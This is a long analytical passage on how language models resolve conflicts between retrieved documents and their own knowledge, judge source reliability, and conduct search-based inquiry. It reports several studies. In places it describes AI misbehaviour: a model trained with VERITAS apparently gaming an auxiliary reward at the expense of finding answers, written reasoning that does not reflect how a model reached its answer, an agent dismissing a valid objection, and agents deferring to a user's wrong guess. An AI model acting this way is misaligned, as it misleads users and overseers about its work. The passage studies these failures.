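A model could get a perfect score on RAG-Stress's main measure by ignoring every document. ClashEval, which is older, also tests the opposite case, in which the document is right and the model is wrong. Wu and colleagues gave six models 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news, each with one document that they had either left alone or altered. Three of the results were:

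| Model | Followed a correct document when its own answer was wrong | Followed a wrong document when its own answer was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 61% |
| Llama-3 | 79% | 53% |

The difference between the columns shows how much more often a model follows correct documents than incorrect ones. It would be zero for a model that followed every document or never changed its answer. The difference was about 59 points for Claude Opus and 30 for GPT-4o, although the two followed correct documents equally often.

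Part of the difference came from how plausible the documents were. For example, the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation is 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. When the document gave 45 mg, the model adopted that figure, but when the document gave 300 mg, it answered 20 mg again. Models also followed documents less often when they were more confident in their own answers. For every 10-point rise in the probability of a model's own answer, its chance of preferring the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Both tendencies are consistent with Bayes' rule. But judging plausibility protects a model only from blatant errors. It can't help a model choose between 1932 and 1935 as the year a bridge opened, because both are equally plausible.

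Newer models can defer even more to the supplied text in some settings. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence before each of 450 questions, many of them about who directed a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the prompt also reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer, the model abandoned correct answers about as often as incorrect ones (98.2% and 98.3%).

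These rates are far higher than those in RAG-Stress, probably because this test used a bare sentence followed by a question, which looks like a premise that the user wants the model to accept. In another version, the conversation already contained the model's own answer, and the user then said that a new source contradicted it. Claude followed the false sentence 85.1% of the time in this version, but only 71.7% of the time for the subjects whose Wikipedia pages had the most views. Well-known facts are likely to occur more often in training data, so this is some evidence that retrieved text is less likely to override facts that a model has learned well.

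Jeripity Venkata uses such differences in set-up to explain why earlier studies disagreed. Longpre and colleagues swapped a new name into existing passages whose other details still fitted the original name, and models kept their trained answers about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the new answer, and models switched to that answer about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata thinks models detected the mismatch in the name-swapped passages, but his experiments don't test this.

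### Planted conflicts and real ones

If the way researchers write a passage can change the result this much, tests with planted errors may be a poor guide to what happens after a real search. Hagström and colleagues compared two synthetic datasets with their collection of web passages about fact-checked claims. They had Llama 3.1 8B judge each claim without documents, and counted a conflict whenever its verdict differed from the passage's. The model's verdict conflicted with 97% of the supporting passages in one synthetic dataset and 71% of the refuting passages in the other, compared with 58% of the supporting passages from the web. Ordinary questions may well produce even fewer conflicts, since fact-checkers tend to choose claims that are in doubt.

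The study also measured how far each passage moved the model, as a share of how far it could have moved. If a passage that refutes a claim raises the probability of the verdict "False" from 0.6 to 0.8, it scores 0.5, because the increase is 0.2 out of a possible 0.4. On the synthetic data, passages that refuted a claim often lowered the probability of "False". This rarely happened with web passages. Models in earlier experiments may therefore have resisted contrary passages partly because the text was strange. No single feature of the web passages, such as length or a reference to an outside source, predicted their influence well. Passages from fact-checking sites were more persuasive, perhaps because they address the claim directly. The study used two fairly small models, so larger ones may respond differently.

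RAG-Stress also relies on altered passages, though people who checked 1,000 of the edits found that 88.1% supported the planted answer, read fluently and met the other requirements. Its rates apply only once a misleading passage is in the input, and don't measure how often a search returns one. If, to use made-up numbers, a search returned a misleading passage for 5% of the questions a model would have answered correctly, and the misleading rate were 20%, retrieval would spoil 1% of those answers. But correct documents can also improve accuracy a great deal. In ClashEval, they raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 47% to 94%.

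### Comparing answers with and without the document

One remedy is to have the model answer twice, once with the document and once without, and keep the answer with the higher average token probability. Wu and colleagues found that this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3% on cases in which either the document or the model's own answer was right.

This comparison favors the document, because models usually assign a very high probability to an answer that appears in their input. Wu and colleagues therefore tried ranking each answer's probability among other answers produced under the same condition, with or without documents. Suppose the model gives "1932" a probability of 0.80 without documents, which is higher than 90% of its closed-book answers. With a document, it gives "1935" a probability of 0.95, but this is higher than only 40% of its answers with documents. Ranking would select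 1932, even though 1935 has the higher raw probability. This method raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 75.4%, but errors in which the model kept its own wrong answer despite a correct document rose from 2.1% to 8.5%.

Even so, the method leaves out much of what Bayes' rule requires. The probability the model assigns to "1935" when the page is in its context probably depends mostly on how clearly the page states that year. A careless website and a set of council minutes could produce the same probability, though they deserve different amounts of trust.

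Another remedy is to make the model write out the conflict before answering. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, had models state the answer the document implies and their own answer, compare the two, identify the claim that causes the conflict, and then resolve it. On 2,250 questions with altered or distracting passages, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 63.0% to 78.1%. But telling the model to override documents that contradicted established facts raised it to 73.5%, so most of the gain didn't need the extra steps. The full procedure helped most when the altered passage named the wrong person or thing. It made no clear difference when the alteration was to a date, as it would be in the bridge example.

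Chen and colleagues also checked whether the written reasoning affected the answers by inserting mistakes into it or cutting it short. These changes greatly reduced accuracy for Gemini but not for the Claude models, which had gained 2 to 5 points from the procedure. A model can therefore write what looks like a careful comparison of two sources and reach its answer some other way. The model also stated its "own" answer with the document already in its context, so that answer may not have been independent of it.

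Training is a third option. *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on debates about conflicting answers so that it uses documents when they are reliable and its own knowledge when they are not. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) finds that existing methods remain biased toward either the document or the model's memory. Both of Wu and colleagues' corrections, for example, made models less likely to copy a wrong document but also less likely to use a correct one.

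### Whether following an instruction can be weighing evidence

One answer can't show whether a model used judgment to resolve a conflict. If it answers "1935", it may only be repeating the page. If it answers "1932", it may have judged the page unreliable, or it may be a model that would have answered "1932" whatever the page contained. A pattern of answers can help, because a model that exercises judgment should adopt the document's answer more often when the document is right than when it is wrong, and more often when it has weak grounds for its own answer.

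Instructions complicate this test because they can reverse a model's answers. In a further experiment, Jeripity Venkata gave five models the same false sentences with two different instructions. When the models were told to use only the document, they gave its answer essentially every time. When they were told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 gave the document's answer 6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8%, and DeepSeek V3 71%.

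Models may even have something like an internal switch between using the text they are given and using their prior knowledge. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer "Where is Paris?" after the sentence "Paris is in England", with an instruction to either follow or ignore the sentence. In each of three models, they found a single direction in one layer's activations that encoded which source the model would follow. Changing the activations along that direction changed the answer, even in versions of the models without this training.

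This seems to count against the evidence view. If the question and the page stay the same, an instruction to trust the page gives the model no new information about the bridge. Feldman and Conee hold that a belief is justified when it fits the evidence, and the same evidence can't make both 1932 and 1935 the more probable year. A model that gives either date depending on the instruction seems to be following a policy and leaving the weighing of evidence to whoever wrote the prompt.

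A defender of the evidence view could reply that telling the model to use only the document changes the question. Jurors told to disregard a confession can still weigh the remaining evidence carefully. Likewise, the model is now being asked what year the page gives, and "1935" is the right answer. This is a good defense of the model, but it implies that the model is relaying the page.

Some instructions do provide evidence about a source. Suppose an operator knows that its index contains only council minutes and tells the model to trust its documents. That instruction could justify replacing the careless source's probabilities (0.6 and 0.3) with the careful source's (0.95 and 0.02). The model should then change its answer from 1932 to 1935. But it should still take its own confidence into account, since a well-calibrated model that was 99% sure of 1932 should keep that answer. An instruction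 to follow the documents even when they appear mistaken would prevent the model from doing so.

So a model following a policy set by a prompt can still weigh evidence, provided that the strength of the evidence on each side can change its answer. The experiments suggest that whether it can depends on the instruction. When Jeripity Venkata told models to use only the document, how well known a fact was made no difference. When he told them to use their own knowledge, Llama 4 Maverick followed the document for 55.9% of the least-viewed subjects and 27.3% of the most-viewed ones. Wu and colleagues similarly found that as GPT-4's confidence in its own answer rose, its preference for the document fell more steeply when the prompt invited it to use its reasonable judgment.

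Minder and colleagues' result doesn't rule out that models weigh the evidence, either. They trained and tested models on a choice between two sources, so it isn't surprising that they found a mechanism for choosing between them. A model could still weigh the evidence before making that choice. Their experiment doesn't test the more important question of whether the reliability of the page and the model's own confidence influence the choice when no instruction determines it.

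Users usually can't see the operator's instructions. This matters most on the instrument view, because "1935 [2]" can be a reading of when the bridge opened or only of what year the page gives. If the operator told the model to follow the page regardless, it is only a reading of the page, and the model's confidence that the bridge opened in 1932 has no effect on the answer.

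## Judging whether a source is reliable and independent

A model has to tell a careful source from a careless one to decide how much a page that gives 1935 should change its answer. A model that only relays what the page says doesn't need this ability, because it can accurately report that the page gives 1935 without judging whether the page is right. One way to test whether a model weighs testimony is therefore to change only a page's stated author and see whether the model's conclusion changes.

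Judging a page about the Harwick Bridge involves asking whether its author could have known when the bridge opened and whether they had a reason to misstate it. Competence also depends on the subject. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) cites a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines, although people often trust newspapers more than individuals. The page's date matters too, since an early article may report only plans. If several pages give the same year, their writers may have found it in different places or copied it from one another.

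### Five pages, or one page five times

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the bridge opened in 1935, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. She then finds five pages that give 1935, each of which was three times as likely to give that year if it is right as if it is wrong. If the authors worked independently, each page multiplies the odds by 3:

0.25 × 3⁵ = 60.75

This is a probability of 60.75 / 61.75, or about 98%. But if four of the pages copied the fifth, the odds are multiplied by 3 only once:

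0.25 × 3 = 0.75

The probability is then 0.75 / 1.75, or about 43%, so 1935 is still more likely wrong than right. If the five pages go back to two independent originals, the odds are 0.25 × 9, or 2.25, and the probability is about 69%.

Once one source has given the year as 1935, a page that copies it adds evidence for that year only if the copier was more likely to repeat it if it was right than if it was wrong. A site that copies whatever it finds would repeat the year either way, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it adds nothing. A more careful copier adds some evidence. If she would repeat 1935 with probability 0.9 if it is right and 0.6 if it is wrong, her page multiplies the odds that it is right by 1.5. Identical wording or a shared unusual mistake can reveal copying, but a model that only counts pages will miss it.

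### Relevance and signs of credibility

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) ran an early test of what makes a model follow one page over another in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* They collected disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and searched Google for pages on each side. They then gave a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", and recorded which side it took. A paragraph's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it.

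The researchers then had a language model edit the paragraphs. Some edits added things that people look for when they judge credibility, such as scientific references or a more objective tone. These edits made little difference to the win rate or lowered it, compared with adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Edits that made a paragraph look more relevant raised the win rate substantially. Adding an opening line to say that the text was about the question was enough, though such a line is no evidence for either answer.

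The models weren't necessarily wrong to ignore the added references, since a paragraph doesn't become more accurate when a language model inserts references into it. Wan and colleagues also left out web addresses and publication dates, so the models often had little information about who had written a page or when. The models they tested, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, are now several generations old.

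Schuster and colleagues put the sources back in. They gave 13 open models pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and organizations. The tables differed in one detail, such as where an organization had its headquarters. The researchers measured how probable the model found the first table's answer without any sources, then attributed each table to an invented source and measured again:

preference = P(first answer | sources named) − P(first answer | no sources)

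If the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.6 when a government agency backs the first table and a social media user backs the second, the model's preference for the agency is 0.1. The models ranked sources similarly, overall favoring government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. These models therefore respond to a source's identity, at least when the input names the source.

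But repetition could reverse the ranking. The researchers set a government agency against social media users in three ways and measured how far the models' preferences moved compared with a single social media user:

| Support for the social media answer | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| One user, with the same table printed twice | 30.0 points |
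| Two users, named above a single table | 6.2 points |

Every model switched to the social media answer in the first two cases but stayed with the government agency's in the third. The models responded mostly to the number of tables, even though a second printing, unlike a second user, could not add evidence. Telling them to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Training one small model to answer the same way with and without repetition, and adding a prompt about credibility, cut the effect from 33.2 points to 7.2.

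### Recognizing a reliable source without relying on it

A model can also label a source as weak without that affecting its answer. To compare stronger and weaker support for correct answers, Kim and colleagues wrote two passages for each of 1,095 science questions, one citing an authoritative source and the other citing an anonymous post or a private individual. Other pairs varied how detailed or recent the evidence was, or whether it came from an experiment or a casual observation.

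They measured confidence by asking the model for a probability, by reading off the probability of the answer's tokens, and by counting how often repeated runs gave the same answer. On 200 of the questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash produced these averages:

| Measure of confidence | Authoritative source | Anonymous or individual source |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the model stated | 0.981 | 0.822 |
| Token probability | 0.944 | 0.955 |
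| Agreement across repeated runs | 0.974 | 0.986 |

The model stated much less confidence when the source was weak, but neither of the other measures fell. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, across all four kinds of pair, stronger evidence raised stated confidence (p = 0.015) and agreement across runs (p = 0.038) but not token probability (p = 0.758). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the strength of the evidence had no effect. These tests compared only a few averages, so the two positive results are not very secure. Because every passage contained the right answer, the experiment did not test whether a model would reject a wrong answer from an anonymous post.

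More direct evidence comes from Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?* In their invented scenarios, two sources disagree. One was right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked models which source had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which report to accept. Then they swapped the records. These are the results for four of the 13 models:

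| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping the records on the model's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |

Taken at face value, the records give a report from the better source a likelihood ratio of 7 (7/8 divided by 1/8) and a report from the other source a ratio of 1. A model should therefore always side with the source that has the better record if nothing else favors either report, which would give an effect of 100 points. Zhang and colleagues don't score either choice as correct, and a model might have become less confident without changing its choice. Still, GPT-5.4 identified the better source every time but seldom acted on that.

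GPT-5.4 did much better on independence. When a speaker repeated a report, the model became only 2.7 points more likely to accept it. A second speaker passing on the same observation added 1.3 points, but a second speaker with a separate observation added 75. For Claude Opus 4.7, the three increases were 17.3, 9.7 and 27 points. Repetition made GPT-6 Sol 23 points less likely to accept the report, while a separate observation made it 42.3 points more likely. These models seem less swayed by repetition than the ones Schuster and colleagues tested, perhaps because each scenario stated which observation a report came from, which web pages rarely do.

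Prompts can change how much weight a model gives a source's record. For Qwen3.5-27B, swapping the sources' records at first changed the choice by only 1 point. Restating the facts about each source raised this to 25.6 points, and organizing them in a list with a general rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64.4. The same prompt changes never raised the effect above 0.6 points for a smaller Qwen model, so a better prompt may not be enough for some models.

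### Impossible statistics

A reader who knows nothing about an author can still check whether the author's claims make sense. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether models do this when sources disagree. They gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources offered different estimates of, for example, how many customers a company keeps. They scored the influence of one source as

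(model's estimate − average of the others) / (source's figure − average of the others)

Suppose an analyst estimates that a company kept 49% of its customers, and the other analysts' estimates average 82%. If the model estimates 60%, the analyst's score is (60 − 82) / (49 − 82), or about 0.67. A score of 0 means that the model's estimate equals the others' average, and 1 means that it equals the analyst's estimate.

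A lone dissenter's figure had little influence by itself, but it had a lot when the analyst plausibly described how they had arrived at it. Adding statistics increased the figure's influence further, even when the statistics were impossible. One analyst surveyed 2,400 customers and reported a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide, when it should have been about 4 points. Across the study's three subjects, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the dissenter a score of 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones.

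When asked to review only the claim about customers, Opus identified the faulty interval every time. In the group chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called a similar interval "suspicious" but still gave the analyst significant weight. The models mostly lacked the ability to spot another flaw, a p-value smaller than the statistical test could produce. No model identified it in more than 23% of reviews.

This also limits what Wan and colleagues' result implies about newer models, which may ignore an added reference but be strongly influenced by statistical language.

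Pradhan and Goley then gave the models a checklist of the exact errors to look for. They conclude that prompts like this produce blanket skepticism, because every model that trusted the impossible statistics less also trusted the valid ones less. Their figures are a little more encouraging, because they show that Opus and GPT-5.4 became better at telling the two apart. With the checklist, the dissenter's score for Opus fell by 0.39 when the statistics were impossible and by 0.18 when they were valid. For GPT-5.4, the falls were 0.22 and 0.04. However, such a checklist works only if its writer already knows what the errors are.

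### Estimating reliability by cross-checking

The designers of a RAG system can also have it judge how reliable its sources are, but simply asking a model to do this may not help much. *ConflictScore* (2026) describes a small experiment in which a model rated how trustworthy the retrieved documents were before rewriting its answers, and its score on TruthfulQA rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, calculate reliability from how often sources agree. Before anyone uses the system, it does the following:

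1. It groups the documents by source and generates factual questions that they should be able to answer.
2. It answers every question separately from each source's documents. An automatic check replaces any answer that doesn't fit the documents with "I don't know".
3. It gives every source a weight of 1. For each question, it adds up the weights behind each answer and provisionally accepts the answer with the highest total.
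4. It estimates each source's reliability, w, as the share of its answers that match the accepted ones, leaving out "I don't know".
5. It gives each source a new weight, v = N × w − 1, where N is the number of sources, and repeats the last three steps, using the new weights, until they stop changing.

When a user asks a question, the system goes through the sources from most to least reliable, stops when it has found a set number with relevant documents, and takes a weighted vote.

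Two of five websites about the bridge might have a reliability of 0.9 and give 1932, while the other three have a reliability of 0.4 and give 1935. Each of the first two gets a weight of 5 × 0.9 − 1, or 3.5, and each of the other three gets a weight of 1. The weighted vote is 7 to 3 for 1932, though a simple majority vote would have chosen 1935. Hwang and colleagues tested the method on artificial sources with different error rates, including some that were right only 10% of the time, and report that it consistently did better than ordinary RAG and unweighted voting.

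The method can fail badly when sources copy one another. Suppose three of the five sites are copies of one another and wrong on half the questions, while the other two are always right. In the first round, the copies outvote the accurate sites wherever they disagree. The copies therefore match every accepted answer and get a weight of 4 each, while the accurate sites match half and get 1.5 each. In the next round, the copies win by 12 to 3, and later rounds cannot correct this. To prevent it, someone would first have to spot the copies and count them as one source.

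### A Google update that never happened

Copying of this kind happens on the web. Lily Ray, who works in search-engine optimization, describes a case in Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026). When she asked Perplexity for news about her field in 2025, it described a September "Perspective" update to Google's ranking system that had never happened. It cited two posts on marketing agencies' blogs, both of which she judged to be AI-generated. The story had spread to other sites, and months later ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews were still describing the supposed update's effects.

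Ray's theory is that one AI-generated article contains an invented detail, automated sites copy it, and AI search then treats the number of pages as agreement. She didn't trace who copied whom, but the theory fits the independence calculation, in which ten blogs repeating a detail from the same source are no better evidence than one blog.

Her own experiment shows that AI Overviews can repeat a false claim even if only one site has published it. In January 2026 she published an article about another invented update, which Google had supposedly approved "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours, AI Overviews was presenting the update as real, although hers was the only site to report it. When she asked about the pizza, the overview linked it to Google's real trouble with pizza-related searches in 2024.

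Ray is an established writer on this subject, so her site would normally be a good source. The better clue that the story was false was that Google hadn't announced an update. If Google announces 95% of its updates, the absence of an announcement multiplies the odds that an update happened by 0.05, which would cancel out a page with a likelihood ratio of 20. ChatGPT repeated the claim too, but added that it didn't match Google's official communications.

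Reputation can't explain the result of a similar test by a BBC journalist, because his personal website had few visitors. He published an article there ranking himself first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. According to the BBC article that Ray quotes, Google's AI Overviews, its Gemini app and ChatGPT all repeated the claim within a day, while Claude didn't treat it as true. Google replied that results can be worse when hardly any pages cover a subject, and that it was working to stop overviews from appearing in such cases. Both tests did involve subjects with little coverage, but readers are also least likely to find a page that corrects a mistake on such subjects.

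### Whether people do any better

Someone might object that people also judge sources by surface signs, yet we don't conclude that they can't weigh testimony. Pradhan and Goley cite experiments in which meaningless equations made research look better to non-experts and irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more convincing. Schuster and colleagues compare their repetition result to the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as more accurate after hearing it just once, sometimes even from a source they had reason to distrust.

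I think the objection succeeds against the view that a model weighs evidence only if it ignores surface signs. A formal style or a government address can be good evidence of reliability if reliable sources have it more often than unreliable ones. But a sign loses its value once unreliable sources can easily imitate it. Wan and colleagues point out that website owners could use findings like theirs to make a model favor their pages. A trick may not fool every reader, but one that works on a widely used model can mislead millions of people in the same way.

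People can also check sources in ways that a model reading search results may not be able to. A reader who doubts the local-history site can call the council or look at the plaque on the bridge. Most readers never do this, but some do, and their corrections can reach everyone else.

### Where a model's sense of reliability comes from

Schuster and colleagues think that models pick up people's views about credibility from their training data, which would explain why a model trusts a government agency more than a social media user. The sources in their study were invented, so the models couldn't have known anything about them and must have relied on general associations with names such as "Civil Registry".

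A problem remains for the evidence view, because a model's reasons for trusting testimony are mostly testimony too. The independence problem can also recur in training data, where it is harder to detect. If a thousand pages in that data copied one article praising the local-history site, the model might learn that the site has an excellent reputation, and nothing in its input would show that the reputation came from a single author. Institutions can also be wrong, and Schuster and colleagues warn that a marginalized person's account may sometimes be more credible than the official one.

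People also learn whom to trust largely from others, so it matters more whether new evidence about a source can correct what the model learned. GPT-6 Sol's results suggest that such evidence can do so in at least some cases, since the model always followed the source with the better record of verified reports. But Zhang and colleagues supplied that record, and an ordinary web page doesn't come with one.

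## Whether search-driven research agents inquire

A search agent that reads a page dating the Harwick Bridge to 1935 can look for the council minutes before it answers. This looks like inquiry, which would go beyond weighing the documents in its input. But an agent could also search repeatedly without ever treating the question as open.

### How a search agent works

Suppose a user asks who owned the ferry that the Harwick Bridge replaced. The agent might plan to identify the ferry first and then its owner. The model writes a query, and the program running it sends the query to a search engine and adds the results to the model's input. Once a result includes the ferry's name, *Maud*, the model can search for "Maud ferry owner", a query it couldn't have written at the start. The model keeps searching until it writes an answer or reaches a limit on searches.

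Commercial "deep research" products do the same thing on a larger scale and then write a report. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited several of them and found that GPT-5's reports averaged about 142 statements and 18 sources.

### How Search-R1 learned to search

The makers of commercial agents publish little about their training, but Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, describe theirs in full. They started from Qwen2.5 models that had no special training in search, and repeated these steps:

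1. The model receives a question and an instruction to reason whenever it gets new information, search if it lacks knowledge, and answer once it needs nothing more.
2. When the model writes a query between two markers, the program searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and inserts the top three passages into the text.
3. The model continues from there. It can take up to four actions, and if it writes neither a query nor an answer, the program inserts "My action is not correct. Let me rethink."
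4. The program compares the final answer with an answer key. The reward is 1 if the two match exactly and 0 if they don't.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the weights, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The calculation skips the retrieved passages, because the model didn't write them.

After 500 rounds of training, the 7-billion-parameter version of Search-R1 gave answers that exactly matched the correct ones for 43.1% of questions, averaged over seven question sets. A model of the same size with ordinary RAG reached 30.4%, and one trained with the same rewards but no search engine reached at most 27.6%. Search-R1 also learned to search more often during training, presumably because searching made a match more likely.

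The reward doesn't depend on whether the agent's queries were sensible, the pages were reliable or the reasoning used those pages. If a misprint in the answer key dated the bridge to 1934, training would reward the agent for answering "1934". Khan and Bhuyan found that rewards of this kind didn't clearly improve citations.

### What inquiring involves

The philosopher Jane Friedman holds that someone gathering information is inquiring only if the question is open for them, meaning that they are curious or wonder about it. A tour guide who asks visitors when a bridge opened isn't inquiring, because he knows the answer. Friedman argues in *Why Suspend Judging?* (2017) that people suspend judgment on a question while they inquire into it, and in *Inquiry and Belief* (2019) that they shouldn't inquire into it while believing an answer. In *The Epistemic and the Zetetic* (2020), she adds that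 someone who wants to settle a question ought to take the necessary steps. For example, a person counting the windows of a skyscraper should keep counting, even though she could learn many other things by looking around the street.

In *Inquiry and Confirmation* (2021), Arianna Falbo argues, against Friedman, that people can properly inquire into a question they already have a belief about. For example, a historian who believes that the bridge opened in 1932 may still check the minutes before her book goes to print. For Falbo, inquiry aims to improve one's epistemic position, which can mean becoming more certain or understanding something better. The disagreement matters for search agents because a model may have an answer in its weights before it searches. On Friedman's account, it should then either leave the question alone or stop believing the answer, while on Falbo's it may be checking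 the answer.

Both accounts are about beings with beliefs and curiosity, which a search agent may not have. But they suggest how an inquirer should behave. The question should guide her searches. She should look for evidence against her leading answer, since a check that the answer couldn't fail wouldn't support it. She should revise her approach if it fails, and revise the question if it turns out to be confused. She should stop when she has enough evidence, and suspend judgment if she can't get enough.

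### Whether the question guides the search

One of Search-R1's recorded runs shows a question guiding a search. The model was asked for the birthplace of the singer with a fragrance called Curious. It searched for the fragrance and found that the singer was Britney Spears, then searched for her birthplace and found that it was McComb, Mississippi.

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, examined such records systematically. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether each query made sense given the reasoning just before it, and whether the reasoning after each search made proper use of the results. A simple text match checked whether the final answer occurred in the last piece of reasoning. These are Search-R1's scores, where 1 is perfect:

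| Measure | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Query follows from the reasoning | 0.935 | 0.817 |
| Reasoning uses the results | 0.685 | 0.564 |
| Answer occurs in the last reasoning | 0.808 | 0.774 |

HotpotQA questions, like the Curious question, require combining documents. Search-R1 was therefore better at searching for the information it needed than at using what it found, especially when the question had several parts.

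Another agent, DeSA, was nearly as accurate as Search-R1 on Natural Questions (46.8% against 48.0%), but its score for using results was only 0.255. Zhou and colleagues describe all the agents' queries as well motivated, yet in their table DeSA scores 0.256 for query motivation on HotpotQA. An agent can evidently answer many questions correctly even when its written reasoning, searches and search results are poorly connected.

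The researchers then used a method they call VERITAS to train a version of Search-R1 with a small extra reward for reasoning that used the search results. The average score for using results rose from 0.608 to 0.697, and accuracy rose slightly, from 43.1% to 44.7%. Giving the extra reward from the beginning of training raised the score further, to 0.766, but accuracy reached only 43.3%. Zhou and colleagues think the model had learned to earn the extra reward at the expense of finding answers.

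All of these scores compare one piece of text with another. They can't show that the written reasoning produced the query.

### Looking for evidence against an expected answer

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested whether a user's guess would bias an agent's search. They built small collections of documents about invented people and events, so the models couldn't already know the answers. Each collection had a balanced set of documents for two names, one of which was correct. An agent could search or open documents up to eight times. In some runs the user added a wrong guess, for example that Maren Corvane wrote some invented tables, and said, "I'm not sure — can you check?"

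The guess made no detectable difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. But it lowered the accuracy of six other models, and they went wrong at different stages:

| Model | Fall in accuracy | Fall in runs that found contrary evidence | Fall in runs that opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 points | 55.5 points | 55.0 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 points | 41.0 points | 42.5 points |
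| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 points | 9.5 points | 32.5 points |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 points | 0.5 points | 7.0 points |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 points | 0 points | 1.5 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 points | 0 points | 1.0 point |

The two GPT models mostly failed to find the documents that contradicted the guess, while Qwen usually found them but often did not open them. The other three models opened them almost as often as before but still did worse. About 45% of the answers MiniMax gave after opening a contrary document still seemed to follow the guess.

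Part of the GPT result may come from the search engine, which matched keywords. An agent that puts "Maren Corvane" in its query will get pages about her, even if it is looking for reasons to reject her. The models may also have been deferring to the user rather than favoring a hypothesis of their own. The effects were smaller and less consistent when the models stated their own guess before searching. Either way, a user who asked for a check got a search that was unlikely to contradict her.

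An instruction to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis raised Qwen's accuracy by 23 points and GLM-5's by 30.1. The same instruction increased how often MiniMax opened contrary documents by 7 points but lowered its accuracy by 10.5. An agent must therefore give objections proper weight as well as find them.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent built on DeepSeek V4 Pro that tested a hypothesis on data it had generated itself and concluded that the hypothesis was false. In its report, the agent raised the right objection, that the artificial data might be harder than real data, and called this plausible. It then dismissed the objection for irrelevant reasons, although an earlier version of its experiment had reached 100% on easier data. This is a single case chosen to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how common the failure is.

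### Changing the approach and the question

Xiao and Yu also tested whether agents would abandon a dead end. They gave each agent a record of ten earlier searches that pursued one, presented as the agent's own. The control record was equally long but contained only neutral searches. They then checked whether the agent's later searches reached the productive documents.

Qwen3-Next found the productive trail every time when it had no record, 87% of the time after a neutral record, and 23.5% of the time after the dead-end record. The dead-end record had no effect on MiniMax and reduced switching by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points in the other seven models. Those seven still switched in more than 80% of cases, so most of the agents usually changed their approach when it wasn't working.

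Changing the question is harder. If someone asks why the Harwick Bridge was a financial disaster, a good inquirer will first find out whether it was one. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) accepts a flawed question as a reason to abstain. Under its definition, an agent abstains properly only if it stops searching and states that the question can't be answered, so expressing doubts while continuing to search isn't enough.

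The DeepTRACE audit tested products on 168 debate questions, many of which took one side for granted, such as why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels. It counted a report as one-sided unless the report had at least one statement on each side. By this lenient standard, 54.7% of GPT-5's deep research reports were one-sided, as were 63.1% of Perplexity's and You.com's, 80.1% of Gemini's and 94.8% of Copilot's in "Think Deeper" mode. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also report that when they framed a question on the same debate each way, each of GPT-5's reports gave only the side that the question assumed.

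One could defend these reports as answers to the questions users asked. A lawyer who asks an assistant for the arguments against a proposal doesn't want the arguments in favor. But "why can't it" assumes that it can't, and a researcher who never checks that assumption takes the main conclusion from the wording of the question. The products' language was at least more cautious than their one-sidedness might suggest, with fewer than 20% of any product's reports both one-sided and strongly confident.

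For each relevant statement in a report, the audit also checked whether any of the report's listed sources supported it. The share without support was 12.5% for GPT-5, 53.6% for Gemini and 97.5% for Perplexity. These figures are rough, because the automated judge agreed only moderately with people (a correlation of 0.62) and about 15% of the linked pages couldn't be read. They also date from August 2025, and the products have changed since. Listing more sources didn't guarantee better support. You.com's reports listed 57 on average, but 74.6% of their relevant statements had no support in any listed source.

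### Knowing when to stop

In another of Xiao and Yu's tests, an agent had only three actions before it had to answer. The first page of results always included one document supporting the correct name, one supporting the wrong name and one neutral document. An agent could therefore search once and read both documents that mattered.

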